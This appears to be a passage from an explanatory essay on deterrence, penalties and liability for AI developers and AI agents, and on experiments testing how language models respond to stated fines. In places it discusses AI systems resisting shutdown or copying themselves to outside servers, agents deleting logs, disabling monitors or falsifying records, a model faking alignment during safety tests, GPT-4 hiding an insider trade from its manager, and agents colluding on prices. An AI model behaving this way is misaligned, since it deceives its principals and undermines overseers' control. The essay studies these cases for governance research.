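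Srinivasan also wants regulators to require a log entry whenever one agent hands work to another, and a verifiable identity that connects each agent to its developer. In the deterrence condition, these rules would raise the chance that a sanction reaches the right company, even if the law on dividing damages stayed the same.

Contracts can shift the cost to another company after a court has assigned it. According to Dickinson Wright, one large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. An outside victim can still sue the provider, but if the provider can then recover the money from its customer, the penalty falls on a company that can't retrain the model and may not be able to pay. If a court awards 1,000 against the provider and the customer has only 50, the provider still bears 950. The terms therefore weaken deterrence most for moderate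 losses that customers can afford.

### Sanctions in a race

Developers racing each other may have more to gain from cutting corners than any of them owns. A 10% chance of losing everything won't deter a company with $50 billion in assets from a violation worth more than $5 billion to it, and the lead in advanced AI could be worth much more than that.

*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race between AI developers. Developers can work carefully, which is slow, or carelessly, which is faster but can end in a disaster where the careless developer loses everything it has gained. Over time, developers copy whichever approach has been more successful.

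In a simplified version with two developers, the race is worth an average of 20 per period if both work carefully. Each is equally likely to win, so each earns an average of 10. Careless work is 1.5 times as fast, which raises the value per period to 30. A careless developer always beats a careful one, so a careful developer with a careless rival earns nothing. The table shows each developer's average earnings without a penalty.

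| Chance of disaster | Both careful | Both careless | Careless, with a careful rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 12 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.5 | 3 |

With a 0.5 chance of disaster, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both developers end up careless. As with the hotels, a penalty can help them if it is large enough. An expected penalty of 5 is enough to keep two careful developers careful, but getting two careless ones to change takes more than 7.5, because a developer that slows down alone loses the race.

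In Han and colleagues' model, careful work spreads without a penalty once the chance of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), where s is the speed of careless work relative to careful work. When s is 1.5, the threshold is 0.78, so a 0.9 chance of disaster is enough. At a 0.2 chance, both developers are better off careless, and a penalty large enough to stop them leaves each of them 2 worse off per period. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, and it happens whenever the chance of disaster is below 1 − 1/s, which is one third in this example. Sanctions therefore help the developers only if the chance of disaster is between one third and 0.78.

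These thresholds depend on whose losses count. In the model, a disaster hurts only the developer that causes it. When the chance of disaster is 0.2, each developer gains 2 from careless work, so careless work is worse for society if a disaster would do more than 10 in harm to outsiders (0.2 × 10 = 2). For the catastrophes Weil has in mind, a penalty that looks like over-regulation from the developers' point of view could easily be justified.

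In a follow-up, *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021) studied punishments that take away speed instead of money. A careful developer can slow a careless rival by giving up some of its own speed. This deters careless work in some conditions, but where the risk of disaster is low it also slows useful innovation. Rewards that speed up careful developers can make the race safer without this drawback. Sanctions on speed also work on a company with no money. A court order that suspends a training run would have a similar effect.

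A regulator rarely knows the chance of disaster well enough to tell which row of the table applies. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) suggests letting developers choose whether to pledge to work carefully, then sanctioning only those that break their pledge. In the model, this leads to good outcomes at every level of risk. SB 53 is somewhat similar in that it penalizes developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, although publishing a framework is compulsory. The weakness in practice is that developers write the frameworks themselves and can limit their exposure to penalties by promising very little.

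## Whether an AI system itself can be deterred

The lawsuits over the Hugging Face incident may change what OpenAI does, but they affect an AI system only through the company that runs it. If the company has lost control of the system, a penalty has to deter the system directly. This can work only if the system values something that an authority can take away, and if the penalized system is either the one that broke the rule or one whose losses the rule-breaker cares about.

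### What there is to take away

The law of agency governs people who act on behalf of others. It steers them partly through bonuses and penalties, which work because people care about their own income. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) argues that AI agents do not by default value money or personal freedom, so it is unclear how a fine or a prison sentence would deter them. AI agents also often cause problems by mistake, and a penalty can't deter a mistake that the agent doesn't know it is making. For example, an AI customer service agent might misstate a refund policy because the question was unfamiliar.

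A developer could build an agent to care about its own bank balance, but Kolt warns that this could backfire. An agent with its own money has a reason to favor itself over its user, which is the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. An agent that values its freedom has a reason to resist being switched off. Companies don't feel anything either, but when the law fines a company, the people who run it can lose bonuses and jobs.

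An AI system may value some things as means to an end. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, imagine a system whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It doesn't value money for its own sake, but it needs computer chips and can't find primes once it is switched off. Losing chips or operating time would therefore set back its goal. This applies only to systems that plan beyond their current task, unlike an agent that books one flight and then stops.

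One proposed substitute for a fine is a penalty in the score the system is trained to maximize. Kolt cites the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who argue that a legal penalty deters a robot only if the robot's algorithm includes the penalty's cost. Other substitutes restrict what an agent can use or whom it can deal with. Salib and Goldstein suggest barring lawbreaking AI systems from certain transactions, much as a dishonest lawyer loses a license.

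The size of such a sanction depends on how much it sets back the agent's own goal. Suppose a purchasing agent tries to complete as many orders as it can. Breaking a marketplace's rules gets it 5 extra orders, and the marketplace has a 0.2 chance of catching it and suspending it for the rest of the job. The suspension deters the agent only if the agent would lose at least 25 orders, since 0.2 × 25 = 5. With 100 orders still to come, the threat is large enough. With 20 left it is too small, so the agent does best to follow the rules until the job is nearly over and then break them.

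When an AI system has many copies, it is hard to decide which to suspend. If 1,000 copies are working toward the same goal, deleting the one that broke the rule removes only 0.1% of their capacity. Salib and Goldstein suggest treating copies that share goals and can coordinate as a single decision-maker. The sanction would then have to apply to all of them, which would also cut off every customer whose copy had done nothing wrong. New versions raise a similar problem. If a developer will replace a system next month, that system has no reason to fear a penalty on its successor unless it cares what the successor achieves.

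The authority also has to be willing and able to carry out the threat. Kolt points out that shutting down an agent may be impractical when a lot depends on it, and that a capable agent may resist. If switching off an agent that runs a power grid would do more damage than its violation did, the operator will be tempted to leave it on, and an agent that foresees this won't be deterred by the threat.

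### Threatening a system that already expects shutdown

In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970), the economist George Stigler argued that penalties have to rise with the seriousness of the offense. If the punishment for a small theft is already the worst available, marginal deterrence is zero and a thief might as well commit a large one.

An AI system with little to lose is also harder to deter. Suppose a system values continued operation at 100, and there is a 50% chance that an authority will catch a violation and shut the system down. If the system would otherwise keep running, its expected loss from violating is 50. If it already expects a 90% chance of shutdown for other reasons, its future is worth only 10 to it, and the expected loss falls to 5. Deterring a violation worth 6 would then require at least a 60% chance of detection, and even certain detection could not deter a violation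 worth more than 10.

Software companies routinely replace old versions, so a system could reasonably expect to be shut down. Salib and Goldstein argue that a company will want to replace a system that shares 40% of the company's goals with one that shares 80%.

The threat of shutdown can cause a violation. Suppose an AI system can try to copy itself to outside servers, and the attempt is equally likely to succeed or end in shutdown. If the system would otherwise keep running, trying to escape lowers its chance of survival from 100% to 50%. If it expects a 90% chance of shutdown, trying to escape raises its chance of survival from 10% to 50%.

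A developer could restore some deterrence by promising to keep retired models running on a few machines unless they had broken the rules. If this cut an obedient system's expected chance of shutdown from 90% to 20%, its loss from a violation would rise from 5 to 40, provided it believed the promise. The developer should also reserve shutdown for the worst violations, because if deleting a log already means certain shutdown, a system that has deleted one loses nothing more by disabling its monitor.

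### A prisoner's dilemma between humans and AI

Salib and Goldstein apply this argument to misaligned AI systems, which have goals that people don't want them to pursue. They model humans and AI as two players, each of which can attack the other or leave it alone. Humans can attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. An AI attack is anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their own goals. In each pair of payoffs, the AI's is listed first.

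| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Humans and the AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 they would get if neither attacked. A legal penalty for attacking wouldn't change the AI's choice, because humans could impose it only if the AI's attack failed, and in that case they would already be trying to destroy or retrain the AI.

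The result depends on the assumption that a successful attack is very profitable. If attacking a peaceful opponent earned 2,500 instead of 5,000, each side would prefer to leave the other alone if it expected the same in return. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs would produce a different game. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve.

In Salib and Goldstein's model, giving AI systems a right not to be deleted or arbitrarily reprogrammed keeps the peace only if humans continue to exploit them. Humans would still make the AI work for them, but would treat it less harshly. If the AI submits, it gets 1,500 instead of 0, and humans get 3,500 instead of 5,000. The AI now prefers submitting to fighting, which would give it 1,000, and humans prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone, which would give them 3,000. If humans left the AI alone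 anyway, it would gain by attacking.

This solution is also fragile. Humans have to give up more than 1,000 to stop the AI from fighting, but they must keep more than 3,000 or they would rather leave the AI alone. Both conditions can hold only if a one-sided attack is worth more than 4,000. Salib and Goldstein show that no concession works at 3,999. With a concession of 1,100 at that value, for example, neither side would stick to a fixed choice, as in the inspection game. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random, and the AI attacks about 9% of the time.

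Humans may also take the right away later. Whatever the AI gains from the right reduces humans' payoff, so the AI has good reason to doubt that they will keep honoring it.

### Making peace profitable

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Humans and AI systems still couldn't make an enforceable contract not to attack each other, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. But they could make ordinary deals, such as trading computing time for a vaccine design.

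In their example of a single sale, each side earns 3 if both keep the deal. Without enforceable contracts, a side that cheats an honest partner earns 5, so both cheat and each earns 1. If the victim can sue, cheating an honest partner earns only 2, so both keep the deal. Property rights stop the company that built the AI from taking what the AI earns. The right to sue over damage prevents people from threatening to destroy the AI unless it accepts their terms.

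Each deal earns a side only 3, compared with 5,000 from a successful attack, but the two sides can trade repeatedly, whereas an attack ends the relationship. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than it would get by attacking a peaceful opponent, so neither has a reason to break the peace.

But mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack earns 1,000 by fighting and 0 by trying to trade. When trade is worth only 5,001, even a 0.1% chance that the other side will attack at the start makes attacking first the better choice. If the chance of an attack is 50%, trade has to be worth at least 6,000, or 2,000 deals, to be worthwhile. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting rights early, before AI systems are dangerous, as a costly signal that humans intend to cooperate.

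These rights would also make AI systems easier to punish. If a system expects to earn 6,000 from future trade, a violation that carries a 10% chance of permanent exclusion has an expected penalty of 600. A court could also impose smaller fines for smaller violations. Salib and Goldstein would base some penalties on how much the violation helped the AI gain power, because an AI that secretly improves its own abilities may not have harmed anyone yet.

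### A stronger opponent and a last deal

Peace becomes harder to sustain when one side is much stronger. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. War is then worth 40% to each, so both prefer any settlement that gives them more than that. If instead the AI has a 95% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 2%, fighting is worth 93.1% to the AI. A settlement is still possible, but the AI will accept only one that leaves humans with less than 6.9%.

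Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI that could defeat humanity with almost no losses, and needed nothing from people, would have no reason to cooperate. They expect rights to matter for systems of roughly human ability, including some well above or below that level. Even with such systems, humans who expect AI to grow stronger may want to attack while they can still win. The rights could also help an AI buy the resources to become unbeatable. The proposed safeguards include a ban on unsupervised self-improvement and a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI tried to take over.

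Trade can remain worthwhile despite a large gap in ability if each side does the work for which it gives up the least. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She does better to pay an accountant $300, because doing them herself would cost her $500 in billings. An AI short of chips might likewise hire people to maintain its servers. But if it is short of energy, which people also need to live, it could do better by letting them starve. The lawyer also cannot seize the accountant's property. For a powerful AI, trade has to be better than both doing the work itself and taking what people own.

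The argument for peace also fails if both sides know which deal will be the last. In that deal, attacking a peaceful partner earns 5,000 and trading earns 3, so both attack. In the deal before it, each side can trade for 3 and then expect 1,000 from the coming war, or attack at once for 5,000. Both attack then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier deal. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation requires a relationship with no fixed end, which they consider plausible because human labor could stay useful for a long time.

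Even without a known end, the parties have to be patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just increase the number of deals needed. But at a discount factor of 0.999 per deal, even an endless series is worth only 3 / (1 − 0.999) = 3,000, so no number of deals can match the 5,000 from an attack. Trade is worth that much only if the discount factor is at least 0.9994. With one deal a day, that means valuing a payoff a year away at about 80% of the same payoff today. If deals were more frequent, the parties could be less patient. Even a perfectly patient AI would gain more by attacking if each deal had more than a 0.06% chance of being the last.

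### Systems that obey whatever the penalty

A developer could avoid these calculations by building a system that refuses to break the law even when breaking it would be profitable. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose designing AI agents this way. They warn against "AI henchmen", loyal agents that will commit crimes for their users. A human assistant might refuse an illegal order out of conscience or fear of prison, but an AI henchman has neither. Under the proposal, AI agents would have legal duties without necessarily having legal rights.

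Law-following agents would help most where the deterrence condition fails, for example when detection is very unlikely or the company can't pay the fine. Such an agent would refuse to post fake hotel reviews regardless of the fine or what a rival does. But its owner loses bookings if the rival's agent does post them, so companies will prefer agents that are willing to break the law for them unless the law requires every agent to obey it. Enforcing that requirement would again depend on penalties against companies.

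In an earlier essay, O'Keefe argued that lawless agents would undermine agreements between AI developers. In the previous section's race with a 0.5 chance of disaster, a developer earns 10 if both work carefully and 15 if it alone is careless. Suppose the two sign a contract to work carefully, with a penalty of 12 for breaking it. If a breach has a 0.5 chance of detection, the expected penalty of 6 outweighs the gain of 5. But if a developer's agents will falsify records to hide the breach, cutting the chance of detection to 0.2, the expected penalty falls to 2.4 and the contract no longer deters cheating. Agents that refused to falsify records would make the contract credible again, provided each developer could check the other's agents.

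An AI agent that follows the law can still cause harm that the law allows. For example, two such agents could tacitly collude, which US antitrust law generally permits. Kolt expects a simple rule against illegal conduct to help, but thinks agents will probably also need subtler rules for interpreting their instructions.

The agent may also only be pretending to obey. Salib and Goldstein describe a study in which Anthropic produced a misaligned version of its model Claude to see whether it would hide its goal during safety tests. The model reasoned that it should "pretend to be aligned" until it had passed them all. A system like this is still making Becker's calculation, in which the probability of detection is the chance that someone is watching. Testing it under obvious supervision shows only what it does when that probability is close to 1. An evaluator would also have to test it when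 it believed that nobody was watching.

### Agents that value one another's payoffs

Obeying the rules may not be enough if the rules can't cover everything that matters. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, May 2026) proves that under certain conditions no system of contracts, fines or rewards can lead self-interested agents to the best joint outcome. As an alternative, it proposes prosocial agents, which value the group's total payoff as well as their own.

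Suppose a contract forces two agents to take part in a joint project, but it can't fine an agent for slacking off because nobody can verify how hard each one works. With payoffs that follow the pattern of the researchers' test games, each agent earns 9 if both work hard and 7 if both slack off. If only one slacks off, it earns 10 and the other earns 7.5. Hard work by both is not an equilibrium, because either agent could gain 1 by slacking off. In the best equilibrium, one agent works hard and the other slacks off, for a total of 17.5 instead of 18.

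A prosocial agent maximizes its own payoff plus λ times the group's total. If both agents work hard, this sum is 9 + 18λ for each. Slacking off alone would change an agent's sum to 10 + 17.5λ, so it keeps working hard if λ is at least 2.

The theorem assumes that, under any contract, there is some chance of a situation where the best joint outcome is not an equilibrium for self-interested agents. It follows almost directly that these agents will sometimes fall short of that outcome. The more useful results show when the assumption holds. It holds, for example, when cheating and honest work leave the same evidence, which is the earlier problem of undetectable violations, or when the gain from cheating exceeds the largest available penalty, which is the problem of uncollectable fines. Huang and colleagues accept that their result fails if contracts can cover every relevant situation or attach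 unlimited payments to the right outcome.

Prosocial agents close the gap if they know which joint outcome is best, if every agent is prosocial enough, and if any agent that departs from that outcome lowers the group's total or, when the total stays the same, gains nothing. A further theorem is that, in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, each agent then earns more than self-interested agents would without a contract. This comparison doesn't cover mixed groups, and Huang and colleagues warn that a single selfish agent can exploit the others and make cooperation collapse.

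Researchers tested the idea on five language models, telling some agents to maximize their own payoff and others to maximize the group's. In a prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort and enforced contracts, selfish agents reached the best joint outcome in 39% of games and prosocial agents in almost all. This mostly shows that the models followed their instructions, since the prosocial agents had been told to aim for that outcome. The selfish agents' behavior is more informative. They usually cooperated when their actions could be checked under the contract, but cheated on effort, which was hidden. In a fishing game that capped each agent's catch, selfish agents still tried to exceed the cap in 28% of rounds, even though the contract was certain to stop them.

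Agents that weren't told whose payoff to maximize reached the best outcome in 9% of these prisoner's dilemmas without a contract, 87% with an enforced contract and 89% with a contract they knew nobody would enforce. For these agents, having an agreement mattered much more than enforcing it. But in simpler games with no contract and no such instruction, four of the five models behaved much like self-interested players, so a developer can't assume that a model will be prosocial by default.

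Prosocial agents can also harm people outside the group. In the pricing game, if both agents keep their prices high, each earns 15, for a total of 30. If one undercuts the other, it earns 20, but the total falls to 25. A prosocial agent prefers high prices if 15 + 30λ is at least 20 + 25λ, which means λ is at least 1. Two such agents would collude even in a single round, without the threat of a price war that a regulator could detect. To prevent this, a developer would have to include the buyers' losses in the total.

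## How language models respond when told about a fine

Researchers can test whether a fine deters a language model by describing the fine in its instructions and recording what the model chooses. The deterrence condition implies that a fine should never make violations more common. In some of these experiments it did, as in a well-known study of parents who were fined.

### Late parents in Haifa

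In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. The centers closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parent was late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six randomly chosen centers then introduced a fine of 10 shekels (a little under $3) per child when a parent was ten or more minutes late, and dropped it after week 16. The table shows the average number of late arrivals per center each week.

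| | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in six centers | Weeks 17–20, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals doubled in the centers that introduced a fine and stayed high after the fine ended. A low chance of being caught can't explain this, because staff were certain to notice a late parent.

Gneezy and Rustichini argue that the fine gave parents information. The day-care center's contract stated a closing time but no consequence for missing it, so parents had to guess. A parent might have thought that each late pickup carried a 1% chance of the center expelling the child, which would be as bad as losing 3,000 shekels, so the expected penalty was 30 shekels. When the center announced a fine of 10 shekels, that parent would conclude that this was the worst that would happen. If the parent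 valued the extra time at 20 shekels, being late would now be worthwhile. On this account, the parents behaved as Becker would predict, because the fine lowered the penalty they expected.

The more popular explanation is that the fine turned a favor from the teacher into a service that parents could buy, so they stopped feeling guilty about being late. Becker's condition covers this only if guilt counts as part of the penalty. Either explanation could account for why lateness stayed high after the fine ended.

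Gneezy and Rustichini's result may not be as general as its fame suggests. A 1998 draft of the study included a seventh center with the fine, where late arrivals hardly changed (6.25 a week before the fine and 6.3 during it). The published version covers ten centers and says that records from two others were incomplete. With the seventh center included, late arrivals would still have nearly doubled, from 7.8 to 14.9 a week. *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, presents a bigger challenge. They described the same situation to people in an online survey, and respondents expected to be late less often if there was a fine. People may not behave as they predict in a survey, but the field study covered only a few centers in one city. Gneezy and Rustichini thought a very large fine might well have stopped parents from being late, and they never argued that every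 fine backfires.

### Twelve purchasing agents

Okamoto and colleagues looked for the same effect in twelve language models acting as purchasing assistants. Each model had to recommend one of five suppliers. The cheapest supplier with the required environmental certificate charged nearly twice as much as the cheapest without it. The uncertified suppliers also had better reviews and delivered faster.

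The researchers worded the rule in three ways. In the command version, a state regulation "requires" certified suppliers for purchases above $1,000. The neutral version mentioned only that the state had enacted a regulation covering such purchases. The optional version added that following it was not mandatory. The researchers paired each wording with either no mention of a fine or one of three fines. An audit was described as "unlikely but possible" for the smallest fine, "possible" for the middle one and "likely" for the largest. Okamoto and colleagues treat these words as probabilities of about 20%, 50% and 80%, which makes the expected fines $480, $2,400 and $5,760. Since breaking the rule saves $2,400, a buyer who cared only about money would break it at the smallest fine and comply at the largest.

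The table gives the share of recommendations that complied, averaged over the twelve models.

| Wording | No fine mentioned | $2,400, unlikely | $4,800, possible | $7,200, likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 98% | 84% | 95% | 99% |
| Neutral | 70% | 45% | 84% | 92% |
| Optional | 15% | 34% | 56% | 73% |

Under the optional wording, compliance rose at every step, as deterrence theory predicts, though it is debatable whether choosing an uncertified supplier is a violation at all under this wording. With the other two wordings, compliance fell when the small fine was introduced, then rose as the fine grew from small to large.

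Even the first column is hard to reconcile with the theory, because most models obeyed a command that stated no penalty. When the prompt left out the regulation, no model chose a certified supplier more than 8% of the time. Stating the rule as a command therefore changed the models' choices far more than any of the fines did.

The drop at the small fine resembles the day-care result, and the same two explanations could account for it. If a model treats a rule without a stated fine as carrying no penalty, Becker's condition can't explain why adding a fine reduces compliance. But a model might infer from the word "requires" that the penalty is serious, in which case an unlikely fine of $2,400 would be milder than the penalty it had assumed. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because no prompt included a statement that the command carried no penalty.

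*Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for the second explanation. In its simulations, language models played people with an opportunity to commit a crime. The simulated crime rate fell as the described punishment became more severe, as deterrence theory predicts. But the rate was much higher when the models were told that people "rarely get in trouble" for the crime than when they were told nothing about punishment, so they apparently didn't assume that crime was safe when punishment wasn't mentioned. However, the models were predicting what a character would do, so the results may reflect what they have read about deterrence more than how they would act themselves.

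### Which models treated the fine as a price

The averages don't show how much the purchasing agents differed. Across all wordings and fines, compliance ranged from 43.5% for GLM 4.7 Flash to 89.5% for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Under the command wording, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance dropped the most at the small fine, from 100% to 34%, then rose to 86% at the middle fine and 100% at the large one. Gemma 4 31B's compliance fell from 100% to 48% at the small fine. Five other models, including Grok 4.1 Fast, complied every time whatever the fine.

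More models reacted badly to the small fine under the neutral wording. Kimi K2.5 dropped from 93% to 40%, DeepSeek V3.2 from 71% to 20% and Grok from 60% to 8%. These drops are harder to interpret because the versions with a fine also left out a statement that the legal department wanted staff to be aware of the regulation. Only the command wording added the fine without changing anything else, so the clearest evidence that a fine can backfire comes from Gemini and Gemma, both made by Google.

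If these models treat a fine as a price, they should be more willing to pay it when the prompt uses a word that sounds like a price. At the middle fine level, Gemini complied in 64% of trials when the prompt said "fine" and 28% when it said "charge". But it complied in 60% when the prompt said "surcharge", which sounds just as commercial. With 25 trials for each word, the evidence is weak.

### Orders, news and deadlines

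One version of the prompt came close to telling the models to apply the deterrence condition. It included a board policy under which departments were to minimize costs, count fines as part of the cost of a purchase, and not let fines prevent savings when the expected fine was lower than the extra cost of complying. With a fine of $7,200, breaking the rule is cheaper only if the chance of paying it is below one third. Since the prompt described an audit as "likely", the certified supplier was the better choice under the board's own policy. Yet compliance averaged 29%, compared with 92% without the policy. Kimi, DeepSeek and Grok each complied in 4% of trials, and Gemini and Gemma in none. These models seem to have responded to the emphasis on saving money without working out which choice saved more.

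A manager's permission had a similar effect. When the procurement director authorized any supplier in a note and promised to handle compliance questions, Grok, Gemini and Gemma never complied, even with the largest fine. The note didn't change the fine or the chance of an audit. A company that relies on a stated fine to keep its agent lawful would therefore also have to control what its managers tell the agent.

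News about enforcement worked much better. With the neutral wording and the small fine, a message that auditors had just caught and fined the Austin office raised Grok's compliance from 8% to 92% and Gemini's from 12% to 80%. This fits deterrence theory, because a recent fine is evidence that the authority enforces the rule. However, two other details in the message may have contributed: it gave the Austin fine as $4,800, twice the amount in the models' instructions, and added that the legal department wanted people to keep it in mind. A message that the Austin office had used a certified supplier and passed an audit also raised Grok's compliance, to 60%. News that the office had broken the rule and escaped an audit tended to lower compliance, but the effect was clear in only two models.

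The models also responded to pressures that carried no legal penalty. With the neutral wording and no fine, average compliance was 94% when the prompt mentioned that local groups had criticized companies for using uncertified suppliers, compared with 69% in that test's control group. The small fine, by contrast, had lowered compliance under the same wording. Deterrence theory could count the damage to a company's reputation from such criticism as a penalty.

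When the employee added that the order had to arrive fast, ten of the twelve models never complied with the rule when the fine was small, and the other two complied less than 10% of the time. The researchers then added an instruction to follow all applicable laws "regardless of user request". With that instruction, Qwen 3.5 Flash complied every time, but no other model did so more than 45% of the time.

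The urgent message made the test unusually hard because it described both certified suppliers' delivery times as too long, so no supplier on the list could satisfy both the law and the employee. The agent faced the same problem as the logistics agent that could meet its Friday deadline only by using an unlicensed courier. A lawful assistant might have answered that no supplier was suitable, but the researchers excluded replies that didn't name one. Across the whole study, they excluded 0.2% to 12.7% of replies for this reason, depending on the model. The result is still relevant to companies because their employees also face deadlines.

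The instruction to obey the law was more useful against other kinds of pressure. Averaged over nine things an employee might say, including the urgent message, it raised Grok's compliance by 76 percentage points but GLM's by only 7, so an instruction that works on one model may not work on another.

Okamoto and colleagues ran 25 trials for each combination of model and prompt. If a model complies in about half of 25 trials, its true rate could be roughly one third to two thirds. Gemini's fall from 100% to 34% is far too large to be chance, but many of the smaller differences could be. All the main results come from one simulated purchase of printer toner under one regulation, though replacing the toner with safety equipment made little difference in the four models tested. Ten of the twelve models were open-weight, and the other two, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, were not their developers'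 most capable models. The study included no Claude model and none of OpenAI's closed models. None of these agents lost anything when they broke the rule, unlike the pricing agents whose simulated profits fell when a regulator fined them.

A company could at least catch most of these violations by reading the agents' replies. In 96% of the 6,743 violations that the researchers classified, the agent mentioned the rule it was about to break. In the other 4%, the agent recommended an uncertified supplier without mentioning the rule. The models that did this most often were among the most compliant overall.

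### Insider trading and the risk of discovery

An agent that conceals its violations is harder to deter. For example, in *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2024), Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 manage investments for a fictional firm whose management was pressing for better results. The model received a tip about a coming merger, which it could not legally trade on. It often bought the shares anyway, then hid the real reason from its manager. Strong prohibitions in its instructions made this less common but did not eliminate it.

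The researchers also varied the stated risk of discovery. As deterrence theory predicts, GPT-4 traded on the tip less often when the possible losses were larger relative to the gains. But it sometimes still traded when discovery was likely and the expected gain was small, a risk that would have stopped someone who weighed the odds carefully.

It is less clear what the experiment shows about the model's motives. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, points out that the prompt cast the model as a trader under pressure to make money, so the model may have been continuing a story about a dishonest trader. The researchers also had the model choose its words partly at random, so a single illegal trade doesn't show that the model favored trading. These distinctions may not matter much to a company facing a fine, since the trade is illegal either way.

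A model's motive for lying matters more when a company tries to prevent concealment. Giving the manager an independent record of every trade removes the reason to lie if the model lies because it expects the lie to work, but if the model is only imitating dishonest traders, the record may expose the lie without discouraging it. Shkolnikov rebuilt the trading scenario for open-weight models and tested them in a guessing game. Some of the apparent deception arose without any sign that the models were trying to mislead. Other tests gave direct evidence that what the recipient knows can change a model's preference for a deceptive answer.

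Researchers still use the scenario. *When Agents Collude* (2026) measures misconduct by how often an agent with the same kind of merger tip buys the shares.

### When models can punish one another

In the examples so far, an outside authority has imposed the penalties. Experiments with public goods games test whether group members will punish one another, and whether punishment makes them cooperate. Each player decides how many tokens to put in a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all players, including those who gave nothing.

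*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a version in which seven copies of the same model played for 15 rounds. Each received 20 tokens per round, and the experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6. If all seven share one pot, a player that contributes 20 tokens gets back only 4.6 (20 × 1.6 / 7), so it gains 15.4 by keeping them. But if everyone contributes all their tokens, each player is 12 tokens better off than if nobody contributes.

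Before each round, players chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that didn't. A player could spend one token to punish another player, who then lost three. If all six other players punished a free rider once, the free rider would lose 18 tokens, more than the 15.4 it had gained. That would satisfy the deterrence condition, but each player would rather have the others spend the tokens, much as an inspector would rather skip an inspection.

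The table compares some of the models with people who played a similar game in a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues. The human figure in the first column covers only the final rounds.

| | Chose the group with sanctions | Average contribution, out of 20 | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.9% | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0.00 |
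| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 0.60 |
| o1-preview | 47.6% | 9.2 | 0.08 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 42.9% | 9.3 | 0.22 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100.0% | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 70.5% | 12.6 | 0.88 |

The last five rows are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Three mostly chose the group without sanctions and two mostly chose the group with them, so reasoning doesn't always lead a model to avoid punishment. The evidence is thin, since o1-preview and o3-mini at its high setting were each run only once, and all of these models are now old.

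In the group without sanctions, o1-mini's stated reasoning was that nothing there enforced cooperation and that contributing nothing would maximize its payoff. Becker's offender would reason the same way, but an offender who can choose where to operate may choose a place with no penalties. A marketplace that fines dishonest agents could drive them to one that doesn't, without making any of them more honest.

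People and the more cooperative models also reached high contributions in different ways. People punished more often than they rewarded, whereas every model preferred rewards. GPT-4o almost never punished, yet none of its copies kept nearly everything for themselves. A general tendency to cooperate seems a more likely explanation than fear of punishment, because copies that almost never saw a punishment had little reason to fear one. Punishment may still have mattered, since a threat can deter without being carried out.

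*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) compared games with and without punishment. Groups of four Qwen 2.5 models played ten rounds, and in one version they could punish each other after seeing everyone's contributions. In human experiments with this game, the option to punish raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20. Among the models, it lowered contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on model size.

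One reason may be that the models often punished the wrong players. For three of the six model sizes, players that contributed more also received more punishment. This is an extreme case of the false-positive problem. When those who comply are punished more than those who don't, larger sanctions make compliance less attractive. The largest model did aim its punishments at low contributors, but contributions still fell from 8.0 tokens to 7.5.

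The models also adjusted too little to what happened in earlier rounds, which limits how much they can learn from being punished. Without punishment, people in this game give about 0.9 tokens less each round as they see others free-riding, but the Qwen models' average contributions stayed level or rose.

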